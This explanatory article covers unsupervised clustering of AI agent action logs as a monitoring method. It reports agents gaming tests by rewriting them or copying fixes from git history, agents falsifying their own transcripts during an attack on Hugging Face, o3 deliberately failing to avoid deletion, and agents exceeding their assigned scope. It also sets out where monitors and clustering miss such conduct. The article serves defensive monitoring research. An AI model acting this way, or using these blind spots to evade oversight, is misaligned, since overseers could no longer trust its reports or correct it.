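# Unsupervised Clustering of AI Agent Action Logs as a Monitoring Tool

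## What is in an agent's action log, and what does it mean to monitor it without labels?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can open files, run commands, search the web or send messages, and it works through a task by making one tool call, reading the result and choosing the next call. Developers usually keep records of these calls, but the records pile up faster than people can read them. One way to handle this is clustering, in which a program sorts the records into groups of similar behaviour and a person looks at a few examples from each group. No one has to define cheating or sabotage for the program beforehand. Reviewers hope that misbehaviour will form its own group, where they will notice it.

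In this short invented example of such a record, a coding agent has to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but gets leap years wrong.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Reads `dates.py` | The text of the file |
| Action 2 | Edits `dates.py`, replacing the fixed 365-day year with a calendar lookup | File saved |
| Action 3 | Runs the tests | 12 passed |
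| Final answer | "Fixed the leap-year bug. All tests pass." | |

An action is one tool call or command and its result, so there are three here. A trajectory is the full ordered record from the task to the final answer, and an action log is a stored collection of trajectories. Real trajectories are longer. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of how command-line coding agents fail, covers 1,794 trajectories with more than 63,000 steps in total, or about 35 steps each.

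Now suppose that in action 2 the agent instead edits the test file, changing the expected answer of the leap-year test to the wrong number that the code already gives. The tests still pass and the final answer reads the same, so someone who sees only those will think the job is done. The two runs differ only in that action, which is the basic reason for looking at actions.

### What logs record and what they miss

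*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording and analysing agent runs. The logging systems it compares commonly keep the arguments and results of each operation, the context that ties the operation to a particular run, and figures such as timestamps, delays and cost. Fewer keep the agent's written reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A logging program can observe a command and its output directly, but it can record reasoning and permissions only if something exposes them and attaches them to the right action. A log may therefore show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether anyone had allowed it to.

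Logs can also omit links between agents. When one agent hands work to another, the log may fully record what each did but not the handover. Most logging code is inside the software that runs the agent, so it can miss activity elsewhere. Monitoring from outside that software, for instance at the operating-system level, captures more of this activity but gives less information about which agent was responsible and what it was working on. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine both approaches.

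Log formats also vary. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) built a tool for marking up agent runs that reads six formats, and they point to uncertainty about what the smallest unit of a run should be. The choice of unit matters for clustering because one rewritten test is conspicuous when each action is clustered separately, but easy to miss when a 35-step trajectory is clustered as a whole.

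A log can also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how these agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small in scale. Any method that works from logs can be misled by such falsifications.

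### Reward hacking, sabotage and evaluation gaming

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task the score was meant to measure, as with the rewritten leap-year test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a gap, Δ = r⋆ − r̃, where r⋆ is the true value of an output to the people who set the task and r̃ is the score it receives. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that raise r̃ while r⋆ gets worse. If both run from 0 to 1, a function that still miscounts but passes the rewritten test has r̃ = 1 and r⋆ = 0, so Δ = −1.

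Reward hacking can exploit a flawed scoring rule or an environment that leaves a way around the task, though *AI Finds A Way* (2026) acknowledges that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. Coding tasks are vulnerable to both. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, runs its tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls that repository. Researchers also have to decide what counts as cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts it as hacking when an agent opens a file of test cases and writes code that returns the listed answers, but not when it only reads the test files. Under that rule, a group of "reads the tests" actions contains no hacking, though some of those actions may be the first step of a cheat.

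Sabotage means deliberately damaging or weakening work that people asked the agent to do or protect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the example of a model that alters the results of AI safety research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word for higher-stakes cases, in which tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions raises the risk of a future catastrophe. Its definition also includes inadvertent tampering. That has some merit for monitoring, because a deleted data file can look the same in a log whether the agent deleted it on purpose or by mistake.

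Evaluation gaming is when an agent behaves differently because a run is a test, which makes the result misleading. One form is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of such behaviours, explains that a model that looks weak may avoid the restrictions that a high score would trigger. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on chemistry questions and planted a note warning that any model that scored highly would face deletion. o3 worked out the correct answers and then failed on purpose.

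These categories overlap. Anthropic lists sandbagging on safety research as a pathway to sabotage, because quietly doing bad work on a real project damages it. Reward hacking and evaluation gaming both make a test result unreliable, but they can have different causes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates them by studying agents that come across a weakness in the scoring while doing the task, and its instructions to the agents never mention evaluation. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and tried to get a passing score anyway, which is reward hacking. To do so, they researched ways to tamper with the scorer and with their own transcripts, and they attacked an outside company mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

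One kind of misbehaviour may also accompany another. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that learned to exploit coding rewards also attempted sabotage in 12% of cases in a safety-research evaluation. This result comes from one set-up, but it is a reason to take a cluster of minor cheating seriously.

### Why labels are scarce

A label, assigned by a person or a rule, marks an action or trajectory as misbehaviour or not. With enough labels, a developer could train an ordinary detector and would have less need for clustering. But if nobody has seen a type of misbehaviour before, there are no examples of it to label.

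*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how some agents on SWE-bench copied the official fix from a project's history. They ran `git log`, a command that lists a project's past changes and, in this case, future ones too. The researchers showed such an action to a judge, a language model asked to say whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit. This is one case with one judge. Zhong and colleagues argue that nobody can count on a judge to catch a kind of cheating it has not been told about, but they do not argue that judges will always be unreliable.

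Known misbehaviour takes a long time to label. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset in which people check errors that AI judges have marked, reports about 20 minutes per trajectory on one benchmark and 30 on another. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 trajectories would take one reader more than eight 40-hour weeks. Careful labelling from scratch takes longer. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding errors in teams of agents, puts the labelling time for an earlier dataset, TRAIL, at about 115 person-minutes per trajectory, including four rounds of checking. METR's investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

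The labels from this work are not always reliable. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step where a failed run first went wrong. When two students read the same trajectory, they named the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of pairs. *Failure as a Process* reports much better agreement, between 0.78 and 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that corrects for chance agreement and on which 1 is perfect. But its annotators started from a language model's draft, which probably helped them agree.

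Most of these figures concern ordinary mistakes. If an agent were hiding something, its log would presumably take longer to read and cause more disagreement among labelers. Labels also become outdated. Ma and colleagues found that each model they tested had its own pattern of errors, so labels from an old model's runs may be of little use for a new one.

### Four settings, from full labels to none

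Ma and colleagues compare detection methods in four settings, which differ in how much is known in advance about the data. In the supervised setting, the detector learns from runs that people or rules have already sorted into normal and bad. In the semi-supervised setting, only a small share of the bad cases are labelled (5% in their benchmark), and the rest of the data is unlabelled. In one-class detection, the detector learns only from trusted normal runs and flags whatever lies far from them. In the unsupervised setting, there are no labels, and the detector gets the unfiltered log, including any misbehaviour.

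Many papers call one-class detection "unsupervised" because nobody has marked any misbehaviour, but someone had to judge that the trusted runs were normal. If a few of those runs contain rewritten tests, the detector may learn that rewriting tests is normal. A method with no labels can still use a comparison group, such as another model's runs on the same tasks, as long as nobody has to confirm that those runs are clean.

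Ma and colleagues class a language-model judge as unsupervised if it has seen no labelled examples, but Zhong and colleagues class judges as supervised because the prompt asks them to check for known kinds of failure. Zhong and colleagues' stricter usage makes more sense if the aim is to find new kinds of misbehaviour. They introduce the term "unsupervised monitoring" to mean showing human reviewers patterns of behaviour without using labels or a list of known misbehaviours.

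### How to tell whether a detector works

Suppose a log holds ten trajectories, two of them reward hacks and eight harmless. A detector ranks all ten from most to least suspicious and puts the hacks second and fifth. A reviewer flags the top three.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1 of the 2 hacks is in the top three | 50% |
| False positive rate | 2 of the 8 harmless runs are in the top three | 25% |
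| Precision | 1 of the 3 flagged runs is a hack | 33% |
| AUC | 12 of 16 pairs are in the right order | 0.75 |
| Rank of the first real case | The first hack is in place 2 | 2 |

AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two hacks and eight harmless runs make 16 pairs. The hack in place 2 outranks seven harmless runs and the hack in place 5 outranks five, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. Unlike the rates above it in the table, AUC does not depend on where the reviewer stops reading. Researchers who care about false alarms often fix the false positive rate at a tolerable level, such as 5%, and report the true positive rate at that level.

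The example's high base rate, two bad runs in ten, makes precision look better than it might be in practice. When misbehaviour is rare, precision can fall sharply even if the true and false positive rates stay the same, a problem familiar from intrusion detection.

AUC and the rank of the first real case can lead to very different judgments of the same detector. Suppose another detector ranks one hack first and the other last. Its AUC is 8 out of 16, no better than guessing, yet the reviewer finds a hack on the first try. This detector would work badly as an alarm that has to catch every case, but well for someone who wants to find out whether a trick exists and can then write a rule for it.

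Zhong and colleagues judge their method by the rank of the first confirmed issue, both as a number and as a fraction of all the actions under review. They count an action as an issue only if it is itself the misbehaviour, such as an edit to a test file, and not merely because it comes from a bad trajectory. To compute the rank they need a rule that recognises the misbehaviour, so they use labels to test the method even though it runs without them.

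A clustering program converts each action or trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then groups nearby embeddings into clusters. This doesn't measure whether behaviour is right or wrong, so any ranking requires a further choice, such as putting first the behaviour that one model shows much more often than others. Even a very distinctive cluster may reflect only a different way of debugging. The reviewer has to know the task to tell whether an action is cheating. For example, reading a project's history is good practice in most software work, but it can be cheating on a benchmark that has left the answers in the history.

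## How does a log become a set of clusters?

Clustering an action log requires deciding what to group, how to measure the similarity between items, and which examples a person should read. Each choice discards some information, which may include traces of misbehaviour.

### Choosing the unit

The smallest practical unit to cluster is a single action. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that Rival Research built for debugging and monitoring agents. It embeds each step of every run separately and clusters the steps of all runs together. The drawback is that this leaves out what came before and after each action. For example, an agent that reads a project's history to learn the team's naming conventions may run the same command as an agent that reads it to copy the fix.

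A window of several consecutive actions keeps some of this context, but someone has to choose its length. A short window can cut off the edit that followed the look at the history, and a long one mixes unrelated work. Some methods instead set the boundaries from the data. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) studied a small neural network that had learned to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Their algorithm cut each run wherever its course changed sharply and then grouped the pieces.

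A whole trajectory keeps everything from the task to the final answer, but single actions are easily lost in it. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) groups still larger units called configurations, each a language model paired with the software that runs it, and represents each configuration by the median of hundreds of SWE-bench trajectories. A median over that many runs is stable, which is useful for comparing products, but it is a poor choice for finding cheating because it will hardly move if an agent cheats in 5 of 300 runs.

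### Counting tools: a worked example

The simplest way to represent a run is to count how often the agent used each kind of tool. Even this takes preparation, because agents use different commands for the same action. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* needed 45 parsers to translate 184 patterns of tool calls and shell commands into one set of action types.

Here are the counts for four invented coding runs.

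| Run | Read file | Edit file | Run tests | Read git history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of counts x and y, it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A and B, the top is 4×5 + 2×2 + 2×3 + 0×0 = 30 and the bottom is √24 × √38 ≈ 30.2, so the similarity is 0.99. For C and D, it is 0.98. Comparing A or B with C or D gives a similarity between 0.47 and 0.52.

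There are two clusters, {A, B} and {C, D}, and the difference is clearly that C and D read the git history. But we can't tell from the numbers whether they were allowed to. They may have been asked to find out when a bug first appeared, or they may have copied an official fix that was left in the benchmark's git history.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a run. A run with counts of (10, 10, 10, 30) has a similarity of exactly 1 with run C, although a reviewer might well want to know why the agent looked at the history thirty times.

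Counts also lose the order of events. Suppose that in run E the agent reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and then looks at the history, while in run F it looks at the history first and then reads, edits and tests. Both runs have counts of (1, 1, 1, 1), so their similarity is 1. But the agent in run F may have taken its fix from the history, whereas the agent in run E had finished its fix before looking there.

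Counting short sequences recovers some of the order. E contains the pairs read–edit, edit–test and test–history, and F contains history–read, read–edit and edit–test. They share two of their three pairs, so their similarity falls to 0.67. Another option is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The edit distance between E and F is 2, because moving the history action takes one deletion and one insertion. Edit distance takes the full order into account, but it puts runs of different lengths far apart even when they do much the same thing. For example, a run in which an agent retries a failing test twenty times will be far from one in which it retries the test twice.

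How much order matters in real logs depends on what one is looking for. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) clustered the actions and results from repeated runs of the same task, so that each run became a sequence of cluster numbers. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these sequences whether a run had succeeded. In eight of nine combinations of benchmark and model, using sequences of up to two or five steps improved the AUC over plain cluster counts by less than 0.01, or made it worse. In the ninth, order raised the AUC from 0.913 to 0.948. Dar found something similar when predicting an agent's next behaviour. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, and also knowing the previous one reduced it by at most another 0.02.

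So counts, perhaps with pairs, seem a reasonable start. But neither result is about cheating. A classifier of success would presumably count a run that passes the tests by cheating as a success, and in cases like E and F the order of actions is the only evidence.

### Embedding the text

A text embedding can capture the difference between an edit to the program and an edit to its tests without anyone planning for it, while a count of edits captures it only if someone has made them separate categories. Gill and colleagues embedded each action and each result as 3,072 numbers. They left out the agents' written reasoning because they found that adding it to the actions and results did not improve predictions of success.

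An embedding captures what the agent is doing, but it also captures nearly everything else in the log, including the programming language, the file names and the subject of the code. Dar lists long blocks of code as one reason agent logs are hard to cluster, because most of the text in them is irrelevant to what the agent is doing.

One way to represent a whole trajectory is to embed each action and average the embeddings. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) adds the standard deviation, which measures how much the agent's activity varied across steps. Together, the average and standard deviation have the same size for runs of any length, which most clustering programs require. But they lose the order of the actions and dilute rare events: in a run of 35 actions, one rewritten test makes up about 3% of the average.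 The paper's alternative is to keep the full sequence of embeddings, which preserves the order and each action's embedding but requires a way to compare a run of 20 steps with one of 60.

Another approach is to have a language model describe each item in plain words and then embed the description. Zhong and colleagues do this for single actions in Hodoscope, and Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) do it for failed attempts at bioinformatics tasks in *OmicsBench*. Shaked and Nagisetty instruct the model to leave out every gene, tissue, file and database name, and to avoid words such as "wrong" or "mistake". One of the example descriptions in their instructions is of an agent that "kept every feature passing a nominal cut" and submitted the whole list where a short one was expected. Agents working on quite different diseases could be described this way, and the embeddings of their descriptions would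 then be close together.

Summaries remove a lot of clutter, but the clustering can only use what they include. If the summary of a `git log` command that exposed the answer says only "inspected the repository", the action will be grouped with thousands of harmless inspections. Summarising also takes a lot of compute because a language model has to read every item, which Dar considers prohibitive at production volumes. An embedding takes little compute and has to be computed only once.

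### Reducing dimensions and forming clusters

Distances tend to become less informative in a space of thousands of dimensions, because most items end up roughly equally far from one another. Many pipelines therefore compress the embeddings first. UMAP, a popular tool for this, is designed to keep neighbouring items close together in far fewer dimensions. Its developers describe its use before clustering as somewhat controversial. It does not completely preserve how densely items are packed, and it can split a real group into several clusters.

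Remman and Lekkas show how much compression can change the clusters, though they used a different tool, PaCMAP. They found 17 clusters in their car-driving data without compression and 42 after reducing the data from 64 dimensions to 13. They preferred the 42 because several of the original 17 mixed obviously different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. They could check this by eye because the car has only a position and a speed. A coding agent's behaviour is harder to plot, so it is harder to know whether a new division is real.

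Three kinds of clustering algorithm are common, and they treat rare behaviour quite differently.

K-means requires the number of clusters, k, to be chosen in advance. It places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the example above, with k = 2 and starting centres at A and C, B joins A, D joins C, and the centres move to (4.5, 2, 2.5, 0) and (1.5, 1, 1, 3.5). The assignments don't change after that. With k = 3, the program would have to split one of the pairs, even if the split is meaningless. K-means also assigns every item to a cluster, so a single bizarre action usually ends up with the actions it most resembles.

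Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It would join A with B, then C with D, and finally the two pairs. The result is a tree that a reviewer can cut into a few broad groups or many narrow ones. However, the program never undoes an early merge, and comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation. One log that Dar analysed has 87,140 actions, which form about 3.8 billion pairs.

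HDBSCAN groups densely packed items and leaves the rest unassigned as "noise", which avoids forcing odd items into clusters. The user sets the minimum cluster size, and the algorithm determines the number of clusters. Any behaviour that appears fewer times than this minimum can't form a cluster.

What happens to the noise matters a great deal for monitoring. Gill and colleagues put it in one extra "outlier" state, which keeps it visible but groups unrelated oddities together. Remman and Lekkas assigned each leftover piece to the nearest cluster, which made the pictures tidier. That is probably the worst option for finding misbehaviour, because it hides the items that fit nowhere.

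### Naming the clusters and choosing what to read

A cluster starts as a number and a list of members. A language model usually reads a few of the members and then names the cluster. In Taxi's simplest mode, the model labels each cluster from a small sample near its centre, without seeing the other clusters. The label therefore describes the typical member, and a reviewer who trusts a label like "Running tests" may never see that the agent rewrote tests in some members at the edge of the cluster.

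Dar therefore also built a slower mode, in which a coding agent examines each proposed cluster. The agent reads examples from the center and the edge, plus a deliberately varied sample. It splits a cluster if the edge looks like a different activity from the core, and merges two clusters if they share their vocabulary and examples. It names the clusters only after their membership has settled, and compares all the names with each other. Shaked and Nagisetty gave their naming model eight central descriptions and three from the boundary, then edited every name by hand.

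Reviewers also have to choose which clusters to open, and those who want to save money or fix common bugs will naturally start with the largest. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), agents decide whether to grant access to a resource. K-means sorted their answers into a cluster of 58, a cluster of 37 and three clusters of one answer each. The program chose the number of clusters with an "elbow" rule, which stops adding clusters when another one no longer makes the groups much tighter. A person then had to say which cluster was the desirable outcome, and the three single answers counted as negligible.

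That makes sense for improving an agent's usual behaviour. In a security review, I expect the opposite order to work better, because three answers take a few minutes to read and an access system that errs once in a hundred decisions may be a serious problem. Other orderings are possible if there is a comparison group. Hodoscope, for instance, prioritises behaviour that is much denser in one group of runs than in another.

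### Clusters often follow the task

The main difficulty is that agents' runs differ mostly because their tasks differ, so a program that groups similar runs will tend to group them by task.

Dar measured this on the SastBench benchmark. Agents running on DeepSeek R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the same 2,737 warnings from tools that scan code for security flaws were real. This produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 actions. Dar counted how often each behaviour occurred in each run and compared the counts by cosine similarity.

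| Runs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two models on the same warning | 0.58 |
| One model on two different warnings | 0.29 |
| Unrelated runs | 0.23 |

Runs that shared a warning were more similar than unrelated runs by 0.35, while runs that shared a model were more similar by only 0.06. The similarity was computed from counts of behaviours, not embeddings of text, so the vocabulary of the code can't be the whole explanation, and the task does shape what an agent does.

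Text embeddings capture the subject matter of an action directly. Dar built two sets of clusters from the same actions. For the first, k-means grouped the embeddings within each type of tool, giving 36 clusters about subjects such as database queries, web redirects and container configuration. For the second, the program matched patterns in the text, such as the name of the tool, the kind of file, or phrases in which the agent says it is looking for protections or recovering from an error. This gave 29 clusters that described behaviour. However, a person or coding agent had to write those patterns, and so needed some idea of which behaviours to look for. The patterns need no labelled misbehaviour, but they are less likely than the embeddings to reveal something unexpected.

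Subject clusters still help a developer see where agents are weak. All four agents judged warnings about certain front-end and network problems correctly only about a quarter of the time, compared with almost 90% for code they identified as third-party or not in production. But these clusters don't reveal an agent that behaves badly in the same way across many subjects.

Even a perfect description of behaviour may miss important differences. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar in behaviour than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and ran the same query, but only one called the code vulnerable.

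### Ways of removing the task

The most direct remedy is to compare only runs of the same task, as Gill and colleagues do. This works well for a benchmark that runs each task dozens of times, but it is much less practical for a deployed agent, whose users rarely ask for exactly the same thing twice.

Another remedy is to subtract the effect of the task. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 trajectories from public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, looking for habits that belong to a model and not to its circumstances. For each feature y of a run, such as how often the agent plans, they estimated a typical offset α for the type of task and an offset β for the harness, the software that runs the agent. They then computed

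y_adjusted = y − (α + β) + c

where c is the average of all the offsets and keeps the numbers on their original scale. If agents on one type of task usually read the history three times more than elsewhere, a run loses those three from its count before anyone compares it with other runs.

Of the 318 features tested, 179 were stable for the same model on the same type of task even after this adjustment. Only 118 of these were also stable across types of task, and 79 could also be used to tell models apart. Many of a model's apparent habits are therefore specific to one type of task.

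If every agent cheats on a task, subtracting what is typical of that task also removes the cheating. The adjustment can therefore reveal an agent that cheats more than the others, but not an exploit that all of them use.

Embeddings need a different treatment. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) addresses a similar problem in ordinary documents, where embeddings of American bills and tweets cluster by source even when they are about the same political topic. It uses linear concept erasure, which finds the directions in the embedding space that a linear model could use to tell the sources apart, and removes them. Bills and tweets about immigration can then fall into the same cluster. The same method could remove differences between tasks from the embeddings of agent logs.

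Erasing known categories from an embedding removes up to one direction fewer than the number of categories. With two sources, that is one direction. Treating each of SastBench's 2,737 warnings as a category could remove up to 2,736 directions, which is most of a 3,072-dimensional embedding. Broad categories, such as programming language or type of task, would be safer because there are fewer of them.

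*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) examines how to remove unwanted source information from embeddings when the sources are unlabelled. One method runs k-means, treats the resulting clusters as the sources, and erases them from the embeddings. This gives the same result as using proper labels if the clusters match the real sources, but if they capture a behaviour instead, the method would erase what a monitor is looking for.

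Dar tried another approach, which starts from a question. A decision model, which outputs probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text, scored 11,760 sampled actions for whether they contained a local mistake, with paths, file names and programming languages masked. From the 594 highest-scoring actions, the system built 28 categories, with instructions never to sort by type of vulnerability. In one example, the agent claimed to have "confirmed the vulnerability" after a failed search. Concluding something from a failed or empty lookup occurred 5.6 times per 1,000 actions for DeepSeek R1 and not at all for Claude. These clusters describe behaviour and are quite useful, but the system found them by first asking about mistakes, which makes it partly a language-model judge.

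### What Taxi's users found in production

Dar also reports five cases from ordinary use of Taxi, most of which came from the simple k-means mode.

The case closest to misbehaviour is a scope violation, in which users told agents to investigate only a particular target and the agents went beyond it. Each run still completed its task, so a check on outcomes did not flag it. A cluster of out-of-scope actions revealed the pattern across many otherwise unrelated runs.

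The other four were faults and waste:

- A search tool silently treated valid search patterns as having no match. The agents worked around it and often finished anyway, but their empty searches formed a distinct cluster.
- Agents worked out the same unchanging fact about the infrastructure from scratch in thousands of separate steps.
- Agents kept trying to use a tool that nobody had installed, and then gave up on that line of work.
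- A revoked access token caused nearly identical login failures in many runs, which looked unrelated until the clustering put them together.

These cases all involve repeated behaviour that was easy to overlook in a single run but obvious once grouped, which is where one would expect clustering to do well. They are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developer, Dar, who calls them anecdotal. He does not report how many clusters the users read to find them, how many turned out to be harmless, or what problems the users missed, so it is impossible to say how efficient the method was. It is also unclear how easily a reviewer could have recognised the scope violation without knowing what the user had asked for.

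Unusual runs were less revealing than repeated ones on SastBench. Dar looked for runs whose sequence of behaviours was improbable for that agent. In most of them, the agent had simply looked in unusual places, such as test files and templates, and correctly concluded that the code was not in production.

### How much clustering leaves out

Shaked and Nagisetty, unusually, report what happened to every item in their clustering, including those assigned to no cluster. They ran 12 models on 97 long bioinformatics tasks and sampled 150 subtasks. A language model summarized every attempt at these subtasks that scored below 0.7 out of 1, leaving out task-specific names. The pipeline embedded the summaries, reduced the embeddings to five dimensions with UMAP, and clustered them using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 60.

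The method found 15 clusters, which held 54% of the failed attempts, and left the other 46% unclustered. Shaked and Nagisetty then set three clusters aside because they did not describe failures by the agents. Two were tool outages. The third mixed attempts that ran out of time with attempts at a single task that used the wrong version of a genome, so one task still affected the clusters despite the careful wording of the summaries. The remaining 12 clusters covered 42% of failed attempts. According to Shaked and Nagisetty, most of the rest failed in one-off ways too rare to form a group.

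The three discarded clusters contained 516 attempts, about 12% of the total, which implies roughly 4,300 failed attempts. The minimum cluster size of 60 is about 1.4% of these. An agent could have used the same trick in 1% of all failures, more than 40 times, without the trick getting its own cluster. A lower minimum would catch smaller groups, but the reviewer would have more clusters to read, and more of them would be chance groupings.

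The method found some conduct that a monitor would care about. One cluster consisted of answers that agents wrote from memory or from earlier turns without opening the data. It made up half of Grok 4.3's clustered attempts and at most 7% of any other model's.

But the pipeline had advantages that a monitor would normally lack. Shaked and Nagisetty already knew which attempts had failed, and the summarising model was given the correct answers. The clustering also covered only failures, so any cheating that earned a good score would not have been in the data. In a separate part of the benchmark, where agents could retry after a wrong answer, some tended to try one multiple-choice option after another until one passed. Shaked and Nagisetty noticed this without using clusters and regard it as a sign of reward hacking.

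### Sensitivity to settings

Different choices can produce quite different clusters from the same data. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 difficult test tasks rather than agent runs, but used the same steps of embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN. Saban varied the weight given to a task's text relative to the pattern of which models passed or failed it.

| Representation | Clusters | Left as noise | Clusters spanning several benchmarks |
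|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% |
| Equal weight | 12 | 26.2% | 66.7% |
| Mostly pass/fail patterns | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% |
| Pass/fail patterns only | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% |

With text alone, most clusters stayed within one benchmark, which is the task problem again. When pass/fail patterns were weighted most heavily, questions from different benchmarks clustered together because the same models failed them. Adding a small amount of text then reduced the noise from 20.3% to 3.0%.

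A score alone can't settle such choices. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close each item is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. Saban's preferred version scored 0.119. A version with somewhat more text had neater clusters, scoring 0.28, but it covered fewer tasks, leaving 23.7% of them as noise. A later run of the preferred version gave 23 clusters instead of 25, which Saban attributes to randomness in the procedure. He also shuffled the pass/fail results 1,000 times, and no shuffled version scored as high as the real data, so there was real structure to find, even though its exact boundaries moved between runs.

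A cluster deserves more trust if it still appears when the seed or settings change. A small cluster that appears in one run but not the next may still contain misbehaviour, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour forms a distinct type.

### Clusters age

Clusters built from one set of runs may not fit later runs, because agents change. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models state plans more often than older ones (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and use cooperative words such as "we", "please" and "thanks" less often (−0.68). An embedding that includes the agent's own words could therefore shift with a new model even if its actions stayed the same. Counts of actions or turns also vary between models. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, weak models on one simple harness stopped after a short sequence of actions, while strong ones explored for more than 40 turns.

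Old clusters can hide such changes. When new runs arrive, Taxi's k-means method assigns each new action to the cluster with the nearest existing centre, and the cluster names don't change. A new way of cheating would get an old label, which might make it look harmless. Clusters based on text patterns handle this better, because an action that matches no pattern remains unassigned, and a growing number of unassigned actions is a warning sign. With k-means, a reviewer could watch for actions unusually far from their cluster's centre.

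Dar acknowledges that an old set of clusters can impose outdated categories on new data. Building a new set from recent runs fixes that, but the new clusters will not match the old ones, so a reviewer can no longer tell whether a behaviour has become more common. The solution is to sort the old runs into the new clusters too, which Taxi allows by keeping separate version histories for the data and the clusters.

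## What has process mining learned from clustering records of work?

Organisations had trouble reading their own logs long before AI agents existed. Process mining is the study of event logs, such as a hospital's records of tests and appointments or a repair company's records of repairs. Each event has at least a case (one patient or one repair), an activity (such as "check the warranty") and a timestamp. The events of one case, in order, form a trace. For an AI agent, a case is one run, an event is an action and a trace is a trajectory.

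The main use of process mining is to discover how people actually work. A program reads the log and draws a process model, a flow chart of which activities can follow which. This works well when most cases take a similar route. When they don't, the result is a tangle of boxes and arrows that process miners call a "spaghetti model". Trace clustering began as a way to fix this by grouping similar cases and drawing a separate model for each group. The clusters only had to make the charts readable, not find a few bad cases.

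### How the measure of similarity changed

*Trace Clustering in Process Mining* (Song, Günther and van der Aalst, 2008) uses the example of a company that repairs mobile phones and navigation systems. Staff check the warranty only for phones and field-test only navigation systems. A single chart for both products might show both steps as optional. It would then allow four routes: both steps, neither step, only the warranty check, or only the field test. Only the last two are correct, and a phone repair with no warranty check would match the chart.

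Greco, Guzzo and colleagues (2006), in *Discovering Expressive Process Models by Clustering Log Traces*, had already found a way to measure this looseness, using two ratios:

completeness = traces in the log that the model allows / all traces in the log

soundness = traces in the log that the model allows / all traces the model allows

If the log contains only the two correct routes, the single chart has a completeness of 2/2 but a soundness of 2/4. Separate charts for phones and navigation systems raise the soundness to 2/2. Greco and colleagues' algorithm starts with one model of the whole log and splits it step by step, looking for features of the traces that the current model describes badly. Each split makes the set of models sounder. The algorithm doesn't guarantee the best possible set, because finding that set is computationally intractable.

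A tighter model is also better for monitoring because it allows fewer deviations, but this depends on what is in the log. A discovered model describes what people did, whether or not they should have. If some phone repairs skipped the warranty check, a model that fits every phone repair will also allow repairs without the check.

Song and colleagues broadened the idea of similarity by describing each case with one or more "profiles", which are lists of numbers. One profile counts activities, another counts the events each person carried out, another counts how often one activity directly followed another, and another records durations and the gaps between events. For an agent log, the profile of people could instead count the actions each agent or model took.

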